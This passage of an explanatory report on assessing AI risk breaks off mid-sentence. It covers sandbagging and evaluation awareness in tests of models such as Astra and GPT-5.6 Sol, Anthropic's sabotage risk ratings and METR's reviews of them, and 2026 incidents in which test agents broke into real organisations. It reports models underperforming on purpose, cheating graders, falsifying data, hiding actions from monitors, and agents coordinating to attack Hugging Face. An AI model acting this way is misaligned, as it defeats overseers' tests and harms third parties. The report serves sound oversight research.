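The gaps still show that by mid-2025 several widely used models could lower their scores quite precisely when asked. The lab calls the gaps only a coarse signal of how severe sandbagging is. They also don't provide a value for s, because the experiment tested whether models underperform when instructed to, not whether they would do so unprompted.

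### Could testers tell?

OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. The company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. It stresses that the setting was adversarial, because its testers had told Astra to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

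How much weight an assessor can give to "no sandbagging detected" depends on how much sandbagging the testers can catch. In the example where 30% of dangerous models sandbag, suppose testers also have a monitor that catches 90% of the sandbagging and never flags a harmless model. If a model gets a low score and the monitor finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 8.9% back to 2.6%. If the monitor catches only 10% of the sandbagging, the chance is still 8.2%.

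A model can only sandbag on its own initiative if it recognises that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness is now common, at least in the reasoning that models write out. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and Sol, using simulated tools, to see how each would behave in real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate in the original, real conversations was 0.76%.

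Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. But Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the tests without saying so. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which Sol saw a real and a simulated conversation and had to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. That is reassuring about the simulation, but Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

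Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour are easier to recognise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days to test it.

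Astra mentioned being tested in half of the runs. If it behaved well in those runs but would otherwise have misbehaved at the same rate as in the other half, its true rate would be about 0.34%, still roughly a hundredth of Sol's. This estimate assumes that Astra mentions a test whenever it recognises one. If it recognised nearly all of the tests and mostly didn't mention it, the 17 cases would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

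OpenAI accepts much of this. It says in the Astra card that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, testers can treat the result like one from a test whose questions the model saw in training. Six days after publishing the card, it added a warning that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look *more* dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, the result is weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute was still investigating this when the card came out.

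### When cheating inflates the score

Testers can also overestimate what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

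| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

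None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval reaches more than five years of full-time work. For some risks, an assessor also wants to know whether the model can find such shortcuts.

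METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

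That was probably the best METR could do, but it's an awkward basis for a safety judgement, because an assessor who uses the trend to fill a gap in the measurements will tend to miss a model that has jumped ahead of the trend. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

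### Is sandbagging rare without instructions?

One could argue that worry about sandbagging is exaggerated. In the clearest demonstrations, including those by Shanghai AI Lab and OpenAI, people told the models to underperform. The models were following instructions, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. Sandbagging can also leave a pattern that a tester could notice. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B, gave two of the answer letters almost 58% of the time when told to underperform. If only 1% of dangerous models sandbagged, the chance that a model with a low score is dangerous would be 2.8% instead of 2.6%, a difference an assessor could ignore.

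The opposing argument is that failing to detect sandbagging proves little when the detection methods are poor. The same paper calls them underdeveloped and cites earlier work in which some leading models underperformed strategically without being told to. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception by language models, leaves open how common strategic deception will become as models grow more capable. Dishonesty can also arise without anyone intending it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the update to the Shanghai report, found that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when flawed data made up only 1–5% of their training set.

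METR found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and would probably notice something worse too. But METR added that it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. Astra, released ten weeks later, showed fewer faults, recognised tests more often and was better at evading monitors when told to. A model would produce this pattern whether it had learned to hide its faults or had really improved, and the published tests can't distinguish between the two.

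Unprompted sandbagging is probably rare in the models tested so far. Nobody has shown that Astra has a motive for it, and most low scores probably have more ordinary causes. But this rarity is less reassuring for models that are better at recognising tests and avoiding detection, because covert sandbagging requires both. Prompted sandbagging is also a risk, because a developer whose model is close to a capability tier has a reason to want a low score and could tell the model to underperform.

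### How to widen the estimate

The EU Code requires testers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, but they can't reduce it to zero. An assessor has to allow for what remains, and can do so by spreading belief over several values of s. Suppose someone gives a 70% weight to sandbagging by 1% of dangerous models, 25% to sandbagging by 30% of them and 5% to sandbagging by all of them. The average is 13.2%, and the chance of danger after a low score becomes

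43.8 ÷ (43.8 + 760) ≈ 5.4%

This is about twice the figure for honest models. The small weight on universal sandbagging accounts for roughly one percentage point of it. If the developer had planned to release the model without extra safeguards only if the chance of danger was below 5%, that point would change the decision. The developer should therefore publish the weights it assigned in the estimate along with the result.

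Sandbagging can only lower a score, so the allowance for it should be one-sided. If a model scores 40%, "40% or more" is a better summary than "40%, give or take five points". Cheating can raise a score, so it needs a separate allowance in the other direction. METR's practice of publishing the result under every scoring rule is a good way to show that allowance.

The weights should also depend on the model. There is reason to raise s if the model often recognizes that it is being evaluated, scores lower than an older model for no known reason, or improves a lot after a little extra training. Evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive is a reason to lower s, although developers put that evidence in a separate misalignment rating, which relies on some of the same tests.

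If the range stays too wide to support a decision, the developer can stop relying on the low score and treat the model as dangerous. OpenAI does something like this in biology, where it applies the safeguards for its High level as a precaution, even though laboratory studies might later show that Astra doesn't need them. This costs money and frustrates some legitimate users, but the case for release no longer depends on whether the model showed its full ability on the test.

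## Deception: how Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low" and then "low"

Whether a model would fail a test on purpose depends partly on its goals. Developers assess this separately as misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and does serious harm without a person directing it. Anthropic has published its reasoning about this risk at length. It rated the risk "very low" in October 2025 and "low" by August 2026.

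### The ratings and what they covered

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. It assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for obligations that the company might face later. In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and then its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the whole company and repeats much of the same argument. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model available only to selected customers. Anthropic rated the risk again in June, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and in August, in its second Risk Report.

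| Date | Main model | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

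The harm is mostly indirect. Anthropic is worried about sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside a powerful organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might falsify safety research results, which could lead the company to trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Anthropic gives priority to cases that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, say from 2% to 3%, so severity here is a change in probability.

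The ratings don't all cover the same risk, so the risk may have changed even when the wording of a rating didn't. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes" that a model might make when the stakes are high. In April, it left honest mistakes out and widened the outcome from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful". A model that hallucinated the result of a safety experiment could therefore count towards the February rating but not the April one. The number of pathways to harm also changed, from nine in the pilot to eight in February, six in April and eight again in August.

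### The February argument, claim by claim

In February, Anthropic mainly argued that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous *coherent* goals, meaning goals it would pursue consistently across many kinds of interaction. A model without such goals is very unlikely to be resisting its testers systematically, which makes their other results easier to trust. Anthropic admits it has a weaker case against context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a few unusual situations.

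Claim 1 is about what to expect before testing the model. Many people had used earlier Claude models, some for high-stakes work, without seeing signs of hidden goals, and Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor. Anthropic also argues that its training doesn't reward seeking power. It asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each training task from 0 to 100 for such incentives, and no task the model managed to score got more than 18. When Anthropic's researchers trained misaligned models on purpose, small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

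Like the 20% in the earlier example of 100 models, this claim sets the estimate that the tests then revise. Its weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a model careful enough to leave no trace for months would produce the same clean record. Anthropic thinks models are very unlikely to become that careful without some visible failures along the way.

Claim 2 is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal activity, monitoring of early use and outside testing. It did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails and sometimes falsified the output of a software tool that had failed. The false results are a small-scale example of deception as a direct harm. In one test with several AI agents, where testers told it to pursue a narrow aim single-mindedly, Opus 4.6 was more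 willing than earlier models to deceive the other agents. Anthropic thinks a simple drive to finish assigned tasks explains these cases well enough.

Claim 3 addresses the risk that deception makes the evidence misleading. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals from such an assessment even if it had them. Part of the evidence is that the model is unreliable. It got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident, and Anthropic doubts that a model with this record could keep up a pretence across thousands of monitored conversations. In the pilot, hallucination also lowered the risk estimate. Opus 4 had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, and Anthropic (2025) counted such errors as a rough limit on the plans it could carry out.

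In a direct test of deception, testers told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. If a plan needed three such successes in a row, each with an 18% chance, it would work about 0.6% of the time, but 18% isn't small for a harm that takes a single act. The monitor didn't necessarily catch the other 82%, since the model may have botched the side task in some of those runs. Anthropic calls this evaluation weak evidence. It had even less confidence in another evaluation, which tested whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers miss it, because its testers hadn't drawn out the model's full ability.

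To check its assessment, Anthropic tried its methods on models its researchers had deliberately misaligned. An automated audit identified seven of ten models with odd behaviours and all four in another group with subtler faults, and a person working with an auditing agent found all three saboteur models. These samples are small, and a method that caught only half of such models would still catch four out of four about once in 16 tries. The test models were also weaker than Opus 4.6. One of the three models the automated audit missed was quietly doing poor research, which could pass for ordinary lack of skill.

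Claim 4 is that Opus 4.6 can't do much complex planning without writing its reasoning down, and can't reliably carry out long plans. To test for hidden reasoning, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model performed no worse, which suggests that the original wording carried no secret content.

The evidence on long plans had become thin. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that most could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members believed that, within three months, better tooling could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher. Staff could be wrong even if they all agreed, and 16 is a small sample. If 17% of comparable staff did believe it, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them one time in 20.

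### The barriers that remain in each pathway

The pathways end in situations that could make a catastrophe easier, such as a model running without permission inside the company. For each pathway, Anthropic judged how many misaligned acts it would require, how hard they would be, and how much reassurance to take from the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and from monitoring and other safeguards.

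| Pathway | What it would take | Reassurance from the model's apparent goals | Reassurance from safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Many easy acts | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few hard acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code that help a later model | Few hard acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupted training data for later models | Some moderately hard acts | Strong | Moderate |
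| A model that copies itself elsewhere and operates alone | Few hard acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| A model that keeps running inside the company without permission | Some hard acts | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorted decisions in major governments | Many moderately hard acts | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic rates the evidence about goals "strong" for harms that would take many acts, because a model would need a consistent aim to carry them out and testers should have noticed one. Other barriers also reduce the risk in some pathways. For instance, ordinary security practice catches some flaws in code, and models have limited access inside governments.

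In every row, Anthropic draws at least as much reassurance from the evidence about goals as from the safeguards, and it never rates the safeguards as strong. Its conclusion therefore depends most on the evidence about goals, which deception could corrupt. If the alignment assessment were wrong, the poor-research pathway would have only weak protection left.

Deception also plays both roles in that pathway. Anthropic calls the pathway sandbagging, using the word more broadly than to mean underperformance on a test. The model might report fake data or give a false explanation of a software fault. Each false statement does a little harm to the research. If the research is about detecting deceptive models, the false statements also damage the evidence for the next risk report.

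### The same words for changing reasons

In the pilot, Anthropic based much of its case on Opus 4's limited ability, arguing that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent action. By February, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability, and Anthropic found it hard to say how far the model was from its next research threshold. The rating hardly changed, but the argument now relied more on the model's goals.

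In April, the comparison with earlier models weakened too. Anthropic gave it less weight because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases had been. The model seemed the best aligned that Anthropic had released, and yet the risk was higher. The April method explains how both can be true. It splits the estimate into two parts:

P(harm) = P(model attempts a harmful action) × P(attempt succeeds | attempt)

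Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attempt falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the chance of success rises from 5% to 20% because the new model is more skilled. The chance of harm then doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

The evidence on deception had also got worse in one respect. In February, Anthropic knew of no misbehaviour in which the model seemed to be trying to hide what was happening from a monitor that could read its reasoning. In April, it reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged the errors acceptable for this model but said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable ones.

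### The formal model of August 2026

In Section 2 of the August report, Anthropic set out the estimate more formally. It defined the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody stops, and divided this into three parts:

total = natural misalignment, through the eight pathways + natural misalignment, through other routes + misalignment that someone engineered

The second part resembles the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Anthropic rates this part as low essentially because it thought hard about what could go wrong and came up with these eight pathways. It rates the third part as low because planting such a fault undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive.

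The first part gets most of the analysis. Anthropic divides it into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (present across a wide range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on context. It then adds up the expected harm from the three kinds. For each kind,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

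| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, as one rating with harm | Low, as one rating with chance | Low |

Only the "high" rating is close to a measurement, because Anthropic has observed such behaviour. Its view that the known kinds of this behaviour would do little harm is a judgement about cases that didn't look catastrophic. The "very low" rating draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, monitoring during training and the alignment assessment. These include many measurements, but Anthropic doesn't calculate a probability from them. It has also become less confident in the experiments since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

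Anthropic's ratings of its safeguards rest partly on tests and partly on assumptions. For many of the harms that could arise inside the company, it relies on four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, at least some would happen where monitoring applies, the monitoring would detect one, and staff would act in time. If each step had a 90% chance given the ones before it, all four would happen about 66% of the time.

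Ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low" are hard to multiply because each can reasonably stand for a range of probabilities. If they mean 1% and 20%, the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is 0.2%. If they mean 0.1% and 5%, the chance is 0.005%, which is 40 times smaller.

The factors also share an assumption. Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. This claim supports the low estimate for unknown misalignment, since testers should have seen signs of it, and the low estimate for safeguard failure. If the claim is wrong, both estimates could be too low.

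| Case | Chance of the case | Pervasive misalignment exists | Safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't hide its behaviour well | 95% | 0.5% | 6% |
| The model can hide its behaviour well | 5% | 10% | 80% |

Someone who averages each factor separately gets about 1% and 10%, and multiplies them to get 0.1%. But the two bad outcomes tend to occur together, so the cases have to stay apart:

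0.95 × 0.005 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43%

That is more than four times as high, and over nine tenths of it comes from the 5% case in which the main claim is wrong. This is easier to see in the formal model than in the earlier reports, because the model shows how many other claims depend on the main one.

### Why the rating rose

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of tests in late July in which models attacked real targets on the internet, and conceded that its formal argument probably still supported "very low". It hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of those tests. The tests also took place after the period covered by Anthropic's report, which ended on 15 July according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

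It can be reasonable to set a rating higher than the published argument supports, because an argument can be mistaken in ways that its own factors don't show, and a surprising incident is evidence of that. Raising the rating beyond the argument works like the safety margin in the EU Code, though it is unclear how large the margin is. Anthropic was right to disclose that the argument alone pointed to a lower rating, because a reader who saw only "low" would have assumed that the whole increase came from the analysis.

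### What METR's reviewers found

METR reviewed the pilot report with far more information than the public had, including the unredacted text, internal documents and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall conclusion and with the ratings of all nine pathways. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

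METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic took the lack of suspicious written reasoning as a sign that Opus 4 did little suspicious reasoning at all. METR replied that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually" without this being obvious in any of Anthropic's tests. METR still thought this unlikely, because of Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

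Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less and give it less access. METR thought a misaligned model might accept less use and access to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also said that its training for reliability would make sandbagging difficult. METR wanted details, because training on short tasks might do little to prevent sandbagging on long ones. METR seems right on both points, although neither shows that Opus 4 was sandbagging.

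METR almost entirely dismissed Anthropic's point that successful jailbreaks of Opus 4 are a sign of its limits. A model that a user can trick may still be very good at complex tasks, so its vulnerability to jailbreaks is very weak evidence about its reliability.

In its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better during testing because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

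METR added that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of misalignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance a model has dangerous goals. If a clumsy model with such goals would cause a visible incident within those weeks half the time, a period without one lowers the chance to about 1%. If a careful model would cause one only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 1.9%. The lack of incidents is therefore weaker evidence against a careful model, which is the kind Claim 3 is about.

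Evidence from public use also comes too late to support the decision to release a model. Anthropic left most of this evidence out of the pilot for a similar reason: it wanted an argument it could apply to later models.

### Can anyone check "very low"?

The most direct check, waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, can't distinguish "very low" from "low" risk. If the true risk were 5% a year, there would still be a 95% chance of a year without a catastrophe. It would take about 58 such years in a row to rule out that figure at the usual 95% confidence level, far longer than any model stays in use. Numerical estimates have the same problem, since outcomes couldn't distinguish 0.1% from 5% either.

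Anthropic said it avoided numbers in the pilot because it didn't think it understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is an honest reason, and a figure such as 0.37% would have been absurd. But Anthropic could have given a wide range, as the EU Code allows, or published individual estimates, which don't require consensus. If half the staff thought the probability was 0.01% and the other half thought it was 2%, readers would learn more from that disagreement than from a verbal rating both groups could accept.

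Anthropic says that its February ratings hold both for the risk it adds to that from other companies and for the risk if all developers had similar models and practices. If ten similar developers each independently posed a 0.1% risk, the total would be about 1%, so "very low" would have to describe both figures. The expected harm can still be substantial when the risk is "very low". For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of raising the probability of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3% adds one in 100,000 to the overall probability. If the catastrophe killed 100 million people, that would be 1,000 expected deaths.

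A one-word rating, like a cell in a risk matrix, can hide a large change in risk. In April, Anthropic had to add "higher than for previous models" to its rating because the scale had no step for the increase it wanted to report.

Even the people who write these documents mix up "low" and "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it called the alignment risk "low" where the main text had "very low". In the summary of its review of the pilot, METR agreed that the risk was "low", and later in the review it agreed that the risk from use inside Anthropic was "very low". The difference probably seemed trivial at the time, but it was the main news about the August report.

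Anthropic also used its February ratings, which were low in all four risk categories, to conclude that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test for society. It may well pass, but readers can't check this because neither the risks nor the benefits are quantified.

The claims underneath the rating are easier to test. Anthropic could predict, for example, how many serious incidents it will find in the next six months and how many of them its monitoring will catch first. That forecast could be shown to be wrong within one reporting period. METR has asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change its conclusion if it came out differently. Doing so would also make the conclusion easier to test, whether it is a word or a number.

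### A developer that grades itself

Anthropic decides what to test, runs most of the tests and chooses the rating, and it earns money from the models it rates. In February, Claude models graded many of the tests of Opus 4.6, so one model might have overlooked another's faults. Anthropic thinks this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important tests and found few cases where the graders had missed something that mattered. Opus 4.6 also showed almost no favouritism when grading work identified as its own.

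One argument for self-assessment is that no outsider knows Anthropic's models and systems as well as Anthropic does. The August report is also some evidence of good faith, since Anthropic raised its own rating when its arguments didn't require it to. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of such reports, but explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because this one disclosed alarming things Anthropic could have kept quiet. He added the condition that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst.

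However, a higher rating may have few consequences for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 but isn't slowing its development work in general. If no decision changes when "very low" becomes "low", the company has little reason to resist the change, and its willingness to make it is weaker evidence of independence than a willingness to give a rating that would stop a release.

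Outside review helped with the pilot. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. METR also confirmed that Anthropic's stated reasons covered the passages it removed from the public text, which ordinary readers could not check.

But METR mostly judged an argument that Anthropic had built from evidence it had collected itself. METR's agreement shows that the conclusion follows reasonably well from that evidence, but only partly shows that the evidence is complete. For instance, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the review depended on, and could publish the questions but not the answers.

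The February Risk Report also gave a "very low" rating to the risk that automated research speeds up science faster than society can adapt. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section doesn't adequately support this rating. Anthropic decides whether to change it.

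## Comparing the estimates with the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Both companies had recently published risk assessments, which outsiders can compare with what happened. The comparison is complicated because the published ratings mostly concerned models in use rather than models under test.

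### The break-in at Hugging Face

In its system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July, OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest model in the family, High for cyber capability but below Critical, the top level. In runs lasting several days, Sol failed to produce a working attack of critical severity on any of the well-protected programs OpenAI gave it. OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, for example by using credentials without permission, but described the absolute rates as low. The company had never seen Sol do something harmful as part of a broader misaligned plan.

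The day before, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests had reached the internet. The test, ExploitGym, asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some running Sol and others a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could cheat.

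Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed this on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced the connection the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

The research model, which the GPT-5.6 card didn't cover, drove most of the attack. But Sol agents also took part, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. One way for a model to count as Critical is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". In its technical report, OpenAI says the incident showed that agents working together can successfully attack hardened production environments. Nobody had given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. This suggests that the two models together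 were not far below Critical, though it is weaker evidence about Sol alone. OpenAI still rated Sol High when it released a new version in August.

The company did change how it runs tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it quarantined the research model and is building stricter isolation. Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of any model at Sol's level or above when it trains or takes tests with software tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

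OpenAI had earlier reasons to act. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some should have triggered an earlier response. Before the system card came out, then, some OpenAI staff had evidence that should have changed the estimate, but by the company's account, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance.

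### Anthropic's three breaches

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how three models gained access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, an internal research model, and Mythos 5, which was released in June with a misalignment rating of "very low".

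The tests asked each model to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact there was a connection, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it didn't stop.
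- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
- The internal model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 had noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Evaluation awareness can therefore create risk as well as complicate measurement. An attack on a simulated target is less worrying if the model correctly identified the target as fake, but only if it can reliably tell fake targets from real ones, which Mythos 5 could not do.

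Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. It stopped all its cyber tests the day it first found suspicious transcripts, and promised closer monitoring of tests and stricter checks on the companies that supply them. In August it raised its misalignment rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported.

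### Which factor was missing?

For break-ins during tests, the chain is short:

expected break-ins = test runs × chance that isolation fails × chance that an agent then attacks a real system

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have treated the middle factor as close to zero, which makes the product close to zero whatever the other two are. Both had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic says this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

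Anthropic assumed isolation, but the connection was open from the start. OpenAI had isolated the agents and tested the isolation, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about.

OpenAI had some reason to expect this. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier internal model that took an hour to get round restrictions on outside access to post a result publicly. Older models had given up at that point, and the company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring, but its monitors for written reasoning did not run on the ExploitGym tests in July. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

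The last factor was also wrong, because OpenAI had measured Sol's behaviour under other conditions, such as simulated coding work. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But impossible-looking tasks were common in this test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also knew that some of its models were persistent.

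The effect of the messages was probably harder to foresee. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the board as the attack grew, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on whether it found the board, which testing agents individually would not have shown. Because the behaviour spread through the board, the 700 attackers represent something closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

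The relevant exposure is the number of runs that had a way out, which nobody could count while assuming that there were none. The total number of runs was the only factor that the companies both controlled and could count.

### A rate of 8%, and what it applies to

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced a figure closer to a failure rate. In July 2026 it found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval is wide because only ten runs included such actions, and it would be wider if the runs influenced each other.

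The institute tested without filters and with internet access, so 8% is not the rate to expect among customers. A public product has filters, and most people don't ask it to hack anything. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that a product's ordinary instructions and software can also cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

Suppose that a hundredfold reduction also applied to AISI's result, and that one customer session in 1,000 resembled its tests. The rate would be

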